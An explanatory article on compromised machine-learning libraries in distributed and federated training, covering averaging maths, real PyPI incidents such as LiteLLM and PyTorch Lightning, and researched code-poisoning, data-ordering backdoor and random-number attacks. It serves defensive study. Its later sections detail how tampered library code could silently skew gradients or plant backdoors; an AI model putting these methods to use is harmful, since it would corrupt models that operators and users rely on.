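# Compromised machine-learning and serialisation libraries in distributed and federated training

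## Who supplies the code that training machines run

Distributed training splits the training of one machine-learning model across many computers. In a data centre, those computers usually belong to a single operator, who divides a large dataset among them. In federated training, the data stays with whoever holds it, such as a hospital or the owner of a phone, and only changes to the model are sent over the network. In both cases, most of the code comes from libraries, which are packages of software written by people other than those running the machines. A library usually needs other packages, called dependencies, and those have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so a short training script can bring in code from many outside projects.

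An attacker could get in through any of those projects. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with software before it reaches its users, who then install the malicious version themselves. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) lists source code, build processes and update mechanisms as the places where this tampering occurs. In late 2022, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a malicious package appeared under the same name as a dependency of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. How much such a package can alter a model depends on how many of the training machines run it and how training combines their results.

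### Data-parallel training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To adjust them, a machine runs some examples through the model, measures the error and computes a gradient: for every parameter, how fast the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Moving each parameter a little against its gradient reduces the error. In data-parallel training every worker, meaning every machine in the cluster, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own batch of examples. The workers then average their gradients and all apply the average. For $m$ workers and the plainest kind of optimiser (the code that applies the gradient), one step is

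$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters before the step, $g_j$ for the gradient from worker $j$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), a design note on the module that synchronises the machines, describes how it works. Before training starts, one process sends its copy of the model to all the others. Each worker then computes its gradients. The module sorts them into buckets and, as each bucket fills, starts an all-reduce, a collective operation that leaves the same mean on every machine. The optimiser on each worker then updates the local copy as if it were training alone. The copies stay identical only because they started out identical and receive the same averages. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) notes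 that the library synchronises the machines without specific user intervention, so the person who wrote the training script handles none of this.

If one of $m$ workers knows what the others will send, it can make a plain mean equal any vector $v$ by sending $g_1 = m v - \sum_{j \ge 2} g_j$. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out more generally that one misbehaving machine can completely skew the average. In a cluster, every copy of the model applies the result in the same step.

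### Federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning under that name, together with an algorithm called federated averaging. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes federated averaging as the most widely used way of combining results.

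The participants are clients, each of which keeps its data and sends only model updates. A server sends out the model and combines what comes back. At the start of a round the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ examples, splits them into batches of size $B$, takes one gradient step per batch, and goes through its data $E$ times. It returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server takes a mean in which clients with more data count for more:

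$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Dividing by $n_{S_t}$, the number of examples held by the clients in that round, makes the weights add up to one. It is often handier to write $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for the local update, the change that client $k$ made. The same rule then reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, \Delta_k$$

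If three hospitals take part with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, their local updates carry weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A cluster synchronises after every step, whereas a federated client takes about $E n_k / B$ steps between two messages, where $E$ is the number of passes over its $n_k$ examples and $B$ is the batch size. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues trained models on 600 examples each, in batches of 50, for 20 passes, which makes 240 steps. A server that received such a model would have no record of those steps and could not repeat them without the client's data, which it does not have, but the operator of a cluster can at least rerun a batch.

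### Who chooses the software

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from Google and many universities, distinguishes data-centre training from "cross-silo" federation among institutions and "cross-device" federation among phones and similar devices. The sizes below are those it gives as typical.

| Setting | Typical size in 2019 | Who chooses the training software | What runs at any one time |
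|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster under one operator | 1 to 1,000 machines | The operator | One image on every worker |
| Federation of institutions | 2 to 100 members | Each member, or a coordinator if the members agree | Anything from one shared stack to a different one at each site |
| Federation of phones | Up to 10 billion devices | The vendor of the app, operating system or device | Several releases of the vendor's software |

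An image is a snapshot of a complete software environment, from system libraries to training script. Operators normally start every worker from the same image, which lets them know what each worker loaded but also gives every worker the same faults. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) note in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* that when one organisation trains a model on several servers, the servers typically all run the same code.

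It is harder to generalise about who supplies the code when the members of a federation are institutions. Avent and colleagues describe one arrangement in which every member runs the same software, delivered alongside the model in a container (a packaged environment much like an image). The federated framework FATE works this way. They doubt that all members would accept frequent software deliveries from the centre, and suggest that a federation could instead standardise its data formats, model formats and network protocols and leave the software to each site.

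Their doubt has some support from practice. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on such federations. One platform developer said that the IT departments of some hospitals were "not willing at all to provide admin access", and expected colleagues to have to travel to at least some of the sites. Others described how hard it is to debug somebody else's system. But the deployments were also centralised in important ways. Each had a single trusted coordinator, and specialised platform companies supply the software libraries and in some cases the hardware. A federation that buys a platform's software may therefore be much more uniform than its list of members suggests.

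Phone owners choose almost none of the training code their devices run. It arrives inside an app or the operating system, and one company, or a handful, runs everything from the device to the server. An update can take weeks or months to spread, so phones in use run several releases at once. Avent and colleagues mention frequent compatibility trouble in Google's own system, where newer server-side software had to work with older versions of TensorFlow, Google's training framework, on the phones. But these releases all come from one supplier, so a fault in an early one may well be in all the later ones.

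"Federated" describes where the data stays, not whether the participants run different software. The word "heterogeneous", common in this literature, doesn't settle that either, since it usually refers to differences in the clients' data. Even nodes that are deliberately varied can share software. In the experiments of Andreina and colleagues, the nodes differed in model architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, yet all used Ray Tune to tune their settings. Two hospitals with no contact can likewise install the same PyTorch release from the same public index.

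### The layers of software on a node

Whether two machines run "the same software" also depends on the layer being compared. The bottom layer is the driver, which lets the operating system control the graphics processors that do the arithmetic. Numerical libraries sit on top of it and supply fast routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. Routines from cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, run in the forward and backward computation of every training step, as *Efficient Training of Convolutional Neural Nets on Large Distributed Systems* (2017) describes for Torch, a forerunner of PyTorch.

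The training framework calls these routines, stores the parameters, computes the gradients and runs the optimiser. It also accepts plug-ins. *(A)iSpy* (2026) examines plug-ins as a route of attack in PyTorch and in ONNX Runtime, a program for running models. Both let outside packages add custom operators, optimisation passes and hardware backends, and a package that registers itself this way takes part in executing the model. The paper's attack avoids broad system privileges, partly because they would make the attack easier to notice.

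Before training can compute a gradient, a data loader has to read examples from storage, shuffle them and group them into batches. Many projects use PyTorch's standard data loader unchanged. Shuffling, setting the parameters' starting values and several common training techniques all need random numbers, so the random-number generator, though small, affects many parts of training. PyTorch can use any of three communication libraries, Gloo, NCCL or MPI, for the all-reduce. Serialisation code turns tensors (arrays of numbers) and other objects into bytes for storage or sending, and deserialisation code rebuilds them. With pickle, Python's built-in format, rebuilding an object can itself run code.

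Avent and colleagues point out that in federated training the server has to send each device a description of the computation as well as the model, and that the device needs a runtime to execute it. Code therefore reaches a phone both in app updates every few weeks and from the server during training, so checking only the app misses the code that the server sends.

Machines that run the same build of a library form a software group, because compromising that build compromises all of them. Groups differ by software layer. Two hospitals with different graphics processors may need different drivers but load the same build of a framework. A tampered driver would then reach only one of them, while a tampered framework would reach both.

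### Four threats that look alike from the server

If a hospital sends the server a local update that pulls the model in a harmful direction, several different things could have happened at the hospital.

A participant is malicious if someone there makes its machine misbehave on purpose, or if an intruder controls the machine. Research on distributed training has mostly studied an extreme version, the Byzantine machine, which can send anything. Chen and colleagues assume that such machines have complete knowledge of the system and can collude.

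The hospital's staff may also be honest and its software uncompromised, but the training examples bad because somebody altered labels or features before training. An attacker who can only poison data cannot write the update directly and can influence it only through the normal training procedure. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of sending malicious updates and conjecture that it is strictly weaker, though they knew of no proof.

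Training code can also contain honest mistakes. Some do harm without any attacker. Avent and colleagues give the example of a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of images, which a server that never sees the images cannot directly detect. Other mistakes are vulnerabilities, which do harm only if someone exploits them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of randomness in machine learning, distinguishes flaws such as poor seeding of a random-number generator from an attacker's deliberate compromise of a library to manipulate its randomness. Writers don't always make this distinction. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists compromised PyTorch dependencies and vulnerabilities in the Hugging Face transformers library together as real-world incidents. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker still has to find and reach each machine with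 a vulnerable library, whereas a tampered library delivers the attack when the machine's owner installs it.

An honest hospital with clean data can unknowingly run a library that someone tampered with upstream. Measures that deter dishonesty don't prevent this. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed said that legal contracts, with penalties for violations, govern their federations, but the researchers note that such contracts add no defence against an actual attack. In this case, a contract would at most punish the hospital, which is a victim. Checking the hospital's identity doesn't help either, because it is who it claims to be. The case is also easy to leave out of a threat model. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sorts adversaries into spectators, participants and aggregators, and an honest participant with tampered software is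 none of these.

The Byzantine model lets a bad machine send anything, including whatever a tampered library produces, so it correctly describes a single machine running such a library. However, the guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for their replacement for the mean, an early example of robust aggregation, requires fewer than half of the machines to be bad. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who has to take over machines one at a time, but much less reasonable for a tampered library that every machine has installed.

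When the participants are phones, a compromised library gives an attacker far more influence than control of a single phone. Suppose the server picks 1,000 of a million phones at random in each of 1,000 rounds, figures within the ranges that Avent and colleagues give. An attacker who controls one phone can expect to take part once during training, while a tampered release on 30% of the phones would supply about 300 of the 1,000 updates in every round. In the federation of three hospitals, a library that adds the same shift $\delta$ to each local update moves the model by $0.6\,\delta$ if only the largest hospital runs it. If all three run it, the model moves by the full $\delta$ because the weights add up to one, and the server has no honest update for comparison.

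## How malicious releases have reached machine-learning users

Python programmers get most of their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can upload a package. To release a new version, a project's maintainers usually run a build script that packs the source code into an archive. They upload the archive with a token, a secret string that proves the right to publish. An installer such as pip then downloads the package and its dependencies. Unless the user has pinned the package to an exact version, pip normally picks the newest compatible release. The package's code may run during installation, when a program first imports the package, or whenever any Python program starts.

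Attackers have distributed malicious machine-learning packages by stealing publishing credentials, injecting commands into a build script, and registering a package name that gets their package installed instead of the real one.

Large libraries give attackers many dependencies to target. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) counted the direct and transitive dependencies of popular packages. They found 305 for transformers, Hugging Face's library of pretrained models, compared with 14 for requests, a widely used package for fetching web pages. No package from the Linux projects in their comparison had more than 150.

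Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising any given dependency each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ dependencies is compromised within a year is then $1-(1-0.001)^n$, or 1.4% for 14 dependencies and 26% for 305. The 0.1% is invented, and independence is doubtful because attackers often use what they steal from one project to break into the next. The count for requests also includes packages that only its developers need, so an ordinary installation may have fewer. Still, pinning transformers while ignoring its dependencies leaves most of the possible routes of attack open.

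### Confusable names and injected build commands

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a fake version of torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds, to PyPI. Nightly builds are unfinished versions for people who want the latest changes, and PyTorch kept the real torchtriton on its own package index. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, it installed the attacker's package for people who used pip to install the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December. The attacker needed no access to PyTorch's systems. PyTorch learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December.

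The malicious program collected the machine's environment variables, its SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. It ran only when a program imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it may never have run it. Users of PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. Names can mislead people who download models in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a weakness at Hugging Face that let outsiders re-register names that had once belonged to legitimate models.

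In December 2024, an attacker compromised the build process of Ultralytics, whose YOLO models detect objects in images. The attacker opened pull requests (proposed code changes) from branches whose names contained shell commands. An automated GitHub workflow inserted the branch names into a command line, which ran the commands. The attacker then got into the release process, and versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 reached PyPI with a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the project's source code. Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed within days because the attacker still had a working PyPI token.

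The malicious releases of Ultralytics and those of LiteLLM in March 2026 differed from the code on GitHub, so reviewing that code would have revealed nothing wrong. The same could have happened to PyTorch. Gao and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that attackers could inject code through the machines that ran its automated builds.

### LiteLLM and the chain of stolen tokens

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many providers of language models. It does not train models, but a team may well have it on its training machines, for example to label data with a language model. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* describes how the attack on LiteLLM began in another project, the vulnerability scanner Trivy. A criminal group known as TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow to steal a Trivy access token. On 19 March 2026 the group used the token to alter 76 of the 77 version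 tags of the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' pipelines, the automated systems that test, build and often publish their code. Pipelines that ran the altered scanner exposed their secrets to the group.

Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, had already noticed an earlier break-in and replaced its credentials. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time, so the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones.

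LiteLLM's pipeline was among those that leaked credentials. On 24 March the group uploaded malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, and three days later it did the same with Telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning about LiteLLM came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI stopped further installations by quarantining the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine.

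PyPI also estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest release automatically. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would be about 258,000 in 152 minutes, and the 119,000 downloads were 46% of that. One pipeline can download a package many times a day, so the number of affected machines was probably lower than the number of downloads. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines.

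Accounts differ on when the malware ran. PyPI says it ran on installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* cites researchers at the security company Endor Labs, who say it ran when a program imported certain parts of the package, and that the later version ran whenever any Python process started. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the later version, 1.82.8, did this by installing a .pth file. Python reads such files at startup for the locations of modules, and executes any line in them that begins with "import". Installing packages often starts further Python processes, which may be why PyPI says the malware ran on installation.

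A team could have run the malware in 1.82.8 on a training machine without using LiteLLM, because another package had installed it as a dependency. Distributed training commonly starts one Python process for each graphics processor, and the code in a .pth file would run in each process before the training script did.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware badly disrupted his computer. It might have stayed online longer if it had caused less disruption.

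After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace long-lived PyPI tokens with short-lived ones that the project's build service obtains for each release, but it was compromised again in October 2026. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked. According to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), they used such tokens both to push malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step gives little protection if attackers can also steal the approver's credentials.

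Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes a .pth file that stole credentials and a second file, sitecustomize.py, that opened a backdoor. Python loads a module with that name every time it starts. The attackers distributed malicious LiteLLM packages through Docker as well as PyPI, so a team that used ready-made container images and never ran pip could still have received one.

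### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a training library built on PyTorch. The user defines the model and the error to reduce, and Lightning runs the training loop, across many machines if necessary. People install it as lightning or under its older name, pytorch-lightning. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026), the fullest account of the attack, reports about 311,000 downloads a day for lightning and 436,000 for pytorch-lightning.

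On 30 April 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2, and 13 minutes later another, 2.6.3. The second carried the same payload with small changes to its loader and metadata. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* interprets these changes as an attempt to get past scanners that had flagged the first. The last clean release, 2.6.1, was published on 30 January.

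The attacker left Lightning's files working and added a hidden directory. When a program imported Lightning, a few new lines in the package's startup file opened a background thread that launched a small Python script and discarded its output. The script downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run about 11 megabytes of scrambled JavaScript. Meanwhile, the user's training run would have started as usual. A notebook that imported Lightning without training anything, or a pipeline that loaded it to read its version number, was just as exposed.

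JavaScript is an unusual choice for an attack on Python users. Snyk explains that the attacker reused a tool from an attack the day before on npm, the main JavaScript package index, and added a small Python wrapper.

The malware searched for GitHub and npm tokens and for cloud credentials, including those that cloud machines obtain from an internal address. It also searched process memory and the user's command history, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. It then tried to spread. With a stolen GitHub token, it could add files to the victim's repositories, and it signed these changes as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to make them look like the work of a coding assistant. It could also insert itself into any npm packages it found on a developer's machine, raise their version numbers and publish them.

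How the attacker got in is less certain. *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database OSV, reproduces the advisory from Lightning AI, the company behind the library. At its last update on 12 May, the advisory described the root cause as still under investigation. Snyk thinks it almost certain that the attacker had stolen the project's long-lived PyPI token and uploaded both archives directly. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The maintainers had marked version 2.6.2 in their source repository on 19 March, but the automated release failed at the publishing step, and on 20 April a user complained that the version was missing from PyPI. When it appeared six weeks late, people waiting for it had no obvious reason to be suspicious. Version 2.6.3 was not marked in the repository and had no corresponding automated release run, so comparing PyPI with the repository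 would have exposed it at once, though the same check would not have exposed 2.6.2.

The attacker also seems to have controlled one of the project's GitHub service accounts, which the maintainers used for routine automated changes. Between 13:13 and 14:07 UTC that day, users posted four public warnings. The service account closed the first after 13 minutes, the second after 15, and the last two after about 80 seconds each. A maintainer replied at 14:11 that the team was investigating. According to Snyk, automated scanners had flagged the release within about 18 minutes of publication, but a user who relied on the project's own page would have seen warnings appear and then close.

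During the same period, the account created and deleted branches with odd names in three related repositories. One belonged to TorchMetrics, a library for measuring model performance. Snyk considers the branch activity a test of what the account could change, and suspects that protection on the main branches stopped it from going further.

The OSV record lists pytorch-lightning as the affected package, whereas GCVE and Snyk name lightning. Snyk adds that pytorch-lightning still delivered a clean version, 2.6.1. Anyone checking old machines for these releases should search for both package names, because searching for only one could miss a compromised machine.

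It should also cover transitive dependencies. On the day of the Lightning attack, someone published malicious versions of two packages from the customer-service software company Intercom. VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack* reports, citing the security company Socket, that Intercom traced the compromise to a local installation of the speech-processing library pyannote-audio, which had installed the malicious Lightning release as a dependency. Intercom's public incident log, *Investigation continues*, confirms that the packages were compromised but doesn't name a cause, so the link to Lightning depends on a second-hand account. If that account is right, credentials from one speech-processing machine were enough to compromise packages for two other programming languages within hours.

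### From stolen credentials to altered training

Of the payloads that investigators described in these packages, the one in Ultralytics mined cryptocurrency and the others stole data, mostly credentials. None changed a batch, a gradient or a model. Before the attacks of 2026, Gao and colleagues had likewise observed that real attacks on machine-learning frameworks targeted the underlying operating system.

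This is only weak evidence that attackers leave training alone, because attacks that are easy to notice are more likely to be recorded. Miners use a lot of processing power and credential stealers have to send what they find over the network, and conventional security tools look for both signs. A release that only made small changes to the numbers in a training run would produce neither, and might never be recorded. The malware in LiteLLM and Lightning could also download further programs, so the archives investigators examined may not contain everything that ran on a particular machine.

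The best-known case of deliberate interference with training involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected and denied reports that the intern had disrupted thousands of graphics processors and caused more than $10 million of damage. According to rumours in China, the intern had planted code through a weakness in Hugging Face software, but ByteDance did not confirm this in its statement. Gao and colleagues list the case among supply-chain compromises, but the details ByteDance confirmed are better evidence of harm by insiders than of harm by malicious packages.

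But stolen credentials can give an outsider much the same access. Many operators run their clusters with Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers on each machine. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 collected Kubernetes credentials and, as ITPro reports, tried to place a privileged pod on every machine in the cluster. A pod is a group of containers that run together, and a privileged one can have nearly as much control over its machine as an administrator. With that control, an attacker could replace the libraries a worker loads or edit training data stored on the machine.

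An attacker can also tamper with training using more limited credentials. Someone with write access to cloud storage can replace a dataset or a saved model, and someone with write access to the container image store can replace the image that every worker will load when it next starts. A GitHub token may let the attacker edit the training script directly. The Lightning malware contained code for changing its victims' repositories, although investigators described that code as a way to spread the malware rather than to alter training.

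An attacker with such credentials can reach workers that never installed the malicious package. Compromising one developer's laptop is enough if it holds the keys to the cluster, even if the cluster runs only carefully vetted libraries. In a federation, the damage depends on whose credentials leak. One hospital's credentials might give an attacker control over only that hospital's contribution to the averaged model. The coordinator's credentials could be far more valuable, because they might let the attacker change the code that the server sends to every member, even if the members have no libraries in common.

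## What a compromised library can do to batches and updates

None of the malicious releases that investigators have described changed a training run, so the evidence for what a tampered library could do to one comes from researchers who wrote such code themselves. In this technique, which they call code poisoning, the attacker changes the training code rather than the data so that the model learns something the attacker chose. Most of the experiments used centralised training. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on federated clients, so it provides the most direct evidence about federations.

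### Where library code touches a training step

A training step passes through library code at eight points, in roughly this order.

| Point in the step | What the code normally does | What tampered code could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and ordering | Reads examples, shuffles them and groups them into batches | Sort, repeat or skip examples |
| Augmentation | Makes random changes to examples, such as cropping or flipping images, to add variety | Add a trigger to some images |
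| Labels | Pairs each example with its correct answer | Swap the answers |
| Random numbers | Supply the chance element in shuffling, augmentation and other operations | Make that element biased or predictable |
| Loss | Measures the model's error on the batch | Add a second goal to the one the user set |
| Gradient | Works out how each parameter affects the loss | Add something to the result |
| Optimiser | Moves the parameters | Change the size or direction of the move |
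| Sending | Packs the gradient or local update for the network | Replace it with other numbers |

Tampering near the top of the table leaves the rest of the step working correctly. If a library changes a label, the framework computes an accurate gradient for the wrong label, and anyone who checks the arithmetic will find no error. Rerunning a suspicious batch with the same library would just repeat the tampering. Code in the last row has much more freedom, because it can throw away the honest result and send anything. (The same code also unpacks incoming messages, which carries a separate risk that a message will run code of its own.)

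A tampered optimiser has different effects in federated and cluster training. A federated client runs its optimiser before it sends its update, so the tampering directly alters what it sends. In a cluster, a worker sends its gradient before its optimiser runs, so the tampering first makes the worker's copy of the model diverge from the others. The worker then sends gradients computed for the wrong parameters.

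### Why a minor package can reach every point

Gao and colleagues explain how a tampered data loader, or even a progress bar, can change the behaviour of other packages in a Python program. All the packages that a program imports share the same memory, with no barrier between them. The name of a PyTorch function is only a pointer to some code, and any package in the program can point the name at different code. Python also keeps one copy of each module it has loaded and reuses it at every later import, so the replacement is still in place when the training script imports PyTorch.

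In a basic, harmless demonstration, a package unrelated to PyTorch sets PyTorch's constant for pi to 3. Any part of the program that later looks up pi in PyTorch gets 3, whichever of the two packages it imported first.

Importing a package lets it change global objects, including functions, classes and constants. When a script calls one of the package's functions, Python also lets that function inspect the chain of calls that led to it and each caller's local variables. Gao and colleagues name tqdm, which draws progress bars, as a typical dependency. Training scripts often call it once per batch, so a tampered version could read the batch and its labels from the script's variables, even though the script never passed them to it.

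Code like this gives conventional security tools little to detect, and an attacker can make it harder to inspect by putting it in a compiled extension. Comparing the loaded functions with trusted fingerprints at run time doesn't help much, since the malicious package can overwrite the fingerprints or the function that compares them. A separate process could inspect the program's memory, but Gao and colleagues think this would be too complicated. They recommend searching the source of every direct and transitive dependency for attempts to overwrite other packages.

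Their proofs of concept all target models in use, and none alters a training run. One replaces a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger, and another swaps a safe image-shrinking method for an unsafe one. Adapting them to alter training seems easy, because the functions that compute losses and apply gradients are Python objects too. *One RNG to Rule Them All* presents a working example built for defence, RNGGuard, which replaces PyTorch's random-number functions in memory during training and leaves PyTorch's files untouched. It relies on the same property of Python that an attacker would.

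### Four workers and one changed label

A one-parameter model is enough to show what a tampered label does to an average. The model is $y = wx$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so the gradient is $(wx - y)\,x$. Each of four workers holds the same example, $x = 1$ with label $y = 2$, so the correct weight is $w = 2$. Training starts from $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.5.

When all four workers are honest, each computes a gradient of $(1 - 2) \times 1 = -1$. The mean is also $-1$, so $w$ moves to $1 - 0.5 \times (-1) = 1.5$, halfway to the right answer. If a library on one worker changes the label to $-2$, that worker's gradient becomes $1 + 2 = 3$, the mean becomes $(-1 - 1 - 1 + 3)/4 = 0$, and $w$ stays at 1. Every later step repeats the same sum, so further training doesn't move it. If all four workers run the tampered library, the mean gradient is 3 and $w$ moves to $-0.5$.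 With further steps it settles at $-2$.

The training log looks more normal when all four workers are compromised than when only one is. With one, the average loss that the workers report stays at 1.5, and an engineer would want to know why the model had stopped learning. With all four, the reported loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125 in the first step and then towards zero. In an honest run, it falls by the same proportion in the first step, from 0.5 to 0.125. The operator would have to test the model with software that does not alter the labels to discover the problem.

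A library that left the label alone but changed the gradient from $-1$ to 3 would have the same effect on $w$. If the library instead reverses one worker's optimiser, that worker's copy of the model stops matching the others. In the first step all four workers send $-1$, but the tampered worker moves its copy to 0.5 while the others move theirs to 1.5. From then on, it computes its gradients on a different model from theirs. If training continues, the three honest copies settle at $w = 3$ and the tampered one at $w = -1$, where the gradients 1, 1, 1 and $-3$ cancel out. The honest workers' copies end up as far above the right answer as they started below it, even though those workers' libraries are sound.

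Federated averaging gives the same result as the cluster when one of four clients has the changed label. If the clients have equal amounts of data and each trains until its own error is zero, three return $w = 2$ and one returns $w = -2$, so the mean is 1.

### Changing only the order of the examples

An attacker can do a lot of damage without changing any example or label. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a model received its training data, or which examples shared a batch. They suggest several places where attack code could be hidden, including the software that samples the data, the storage manager and the code that fetches examples in advance.

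The order of examples matters because each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose the one-parameter model starts from $w = 0$ and has two examples, both with $x = 1$, one labelled 2 and the other $-2$. Training on the 2 first moves $w$ to 1 and then to $-0.5$, while training on the $-2$ first moves it to $-1$ and then to 0.5.

More generally, let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients on two batches at the starting parameters $\theta$. A step on batch $a$ followed by a step on batch $b$ leads approximately to

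$$\theta - \eta\,(g_a + g_b) + \eta^2 H_b\, g_a$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_b$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch $b$. Swapping the batches leaves the first two terms as they were but turns the last into $\eta^2 H_a\, g_b$. Over a whole epoch, meaning one pass through the data, there is a term like this for every pair of batches. With a small learning rate each one is tiny, and in random order they have no consistent direction. The attacker tries to line them up.

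The attack sorts data by loss because finding the worst possible order would take too much computation. During the first epoch, the malicious code passes the data on normally and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches, so it never needs access to the real model. From the second epoch, it sorts examples or batches by the surrogate's loss before supplying them, for example from lowest to highest.

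Shumailov and colleagues tried four sorting rules on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on AG News, a set of news articles labelled by topic. The ranges below give the percentage of test examples the model classified correctly across all four rules.

| What the attacker changed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| The order of whole batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
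| Which examples shared a batch | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

Regrouping examples does far more harm because a batch of only easy or only hard examples no longer resembles the dataset. The last row understates the damage to the image models because each figure comes from the best point in training, which with regrouping was the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost every later epoch, the image models performed little better than chance.

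Reordering whole batches had a milder effect, and none on the news classifier. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on new images by about 12 percentage points but raised accuracy on the training data from 95.5% to more than 99%, so someone watching only the training figures would have thought the run was going unusually well.

The same paper shows how to plant a backdoor using only genuine examples. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attack code works out what gradient a batch of doctored images would produce, searches the real dataset for images that together produce nearly the same gradient, and trains the model on those. The trigger worked on 91% (±13 points) of test images when the attacker could compute the real model's loss, and on 68% (±19 points) when the attacker had only a surrogate model. Ordinary poisoning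 with doctored images reached 99%. The spread is wide, so an attacker couldn't count on success, but an auditor who inspected the dataset afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

Shumailov and colleagues did not test the attack in federated training, which might suit it rather well, because a tampered loader could arrange all the steps a client takes between two messages to the server, and the server would not see them. In a cluster, by contrast, one worker's batch is only one of many that go into each step. Both points are inferences from how the two kinds of training work, and nobody seems to have measured either.

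### Tampering with random numbers

Shuffling protects against sorted batches only if the random numbers it uses are sound. Augmentation also depends on random numbers, as does dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* collects published attacks on several uses of random numbers. An attacker who controls dropout can stop a model from learning a chosen class properly. Biased augmentation can plant a backdoor. If all the parameters start with the same value, they receive the same gradients and the network can't learn distinct features.

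An attacker can interfere with batches by compromising a library that the training framework depends on. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. A library that fixes the seed therefore makes the batch order and the starting parameters predictable. The paper describes attacks on seeds and dependencies as more covert than attacks on the framework itself, though compromising the framework gives an attacker more control. Some frameworks get their random numbers through several layers of other libraries, which makes the source hard to verify.

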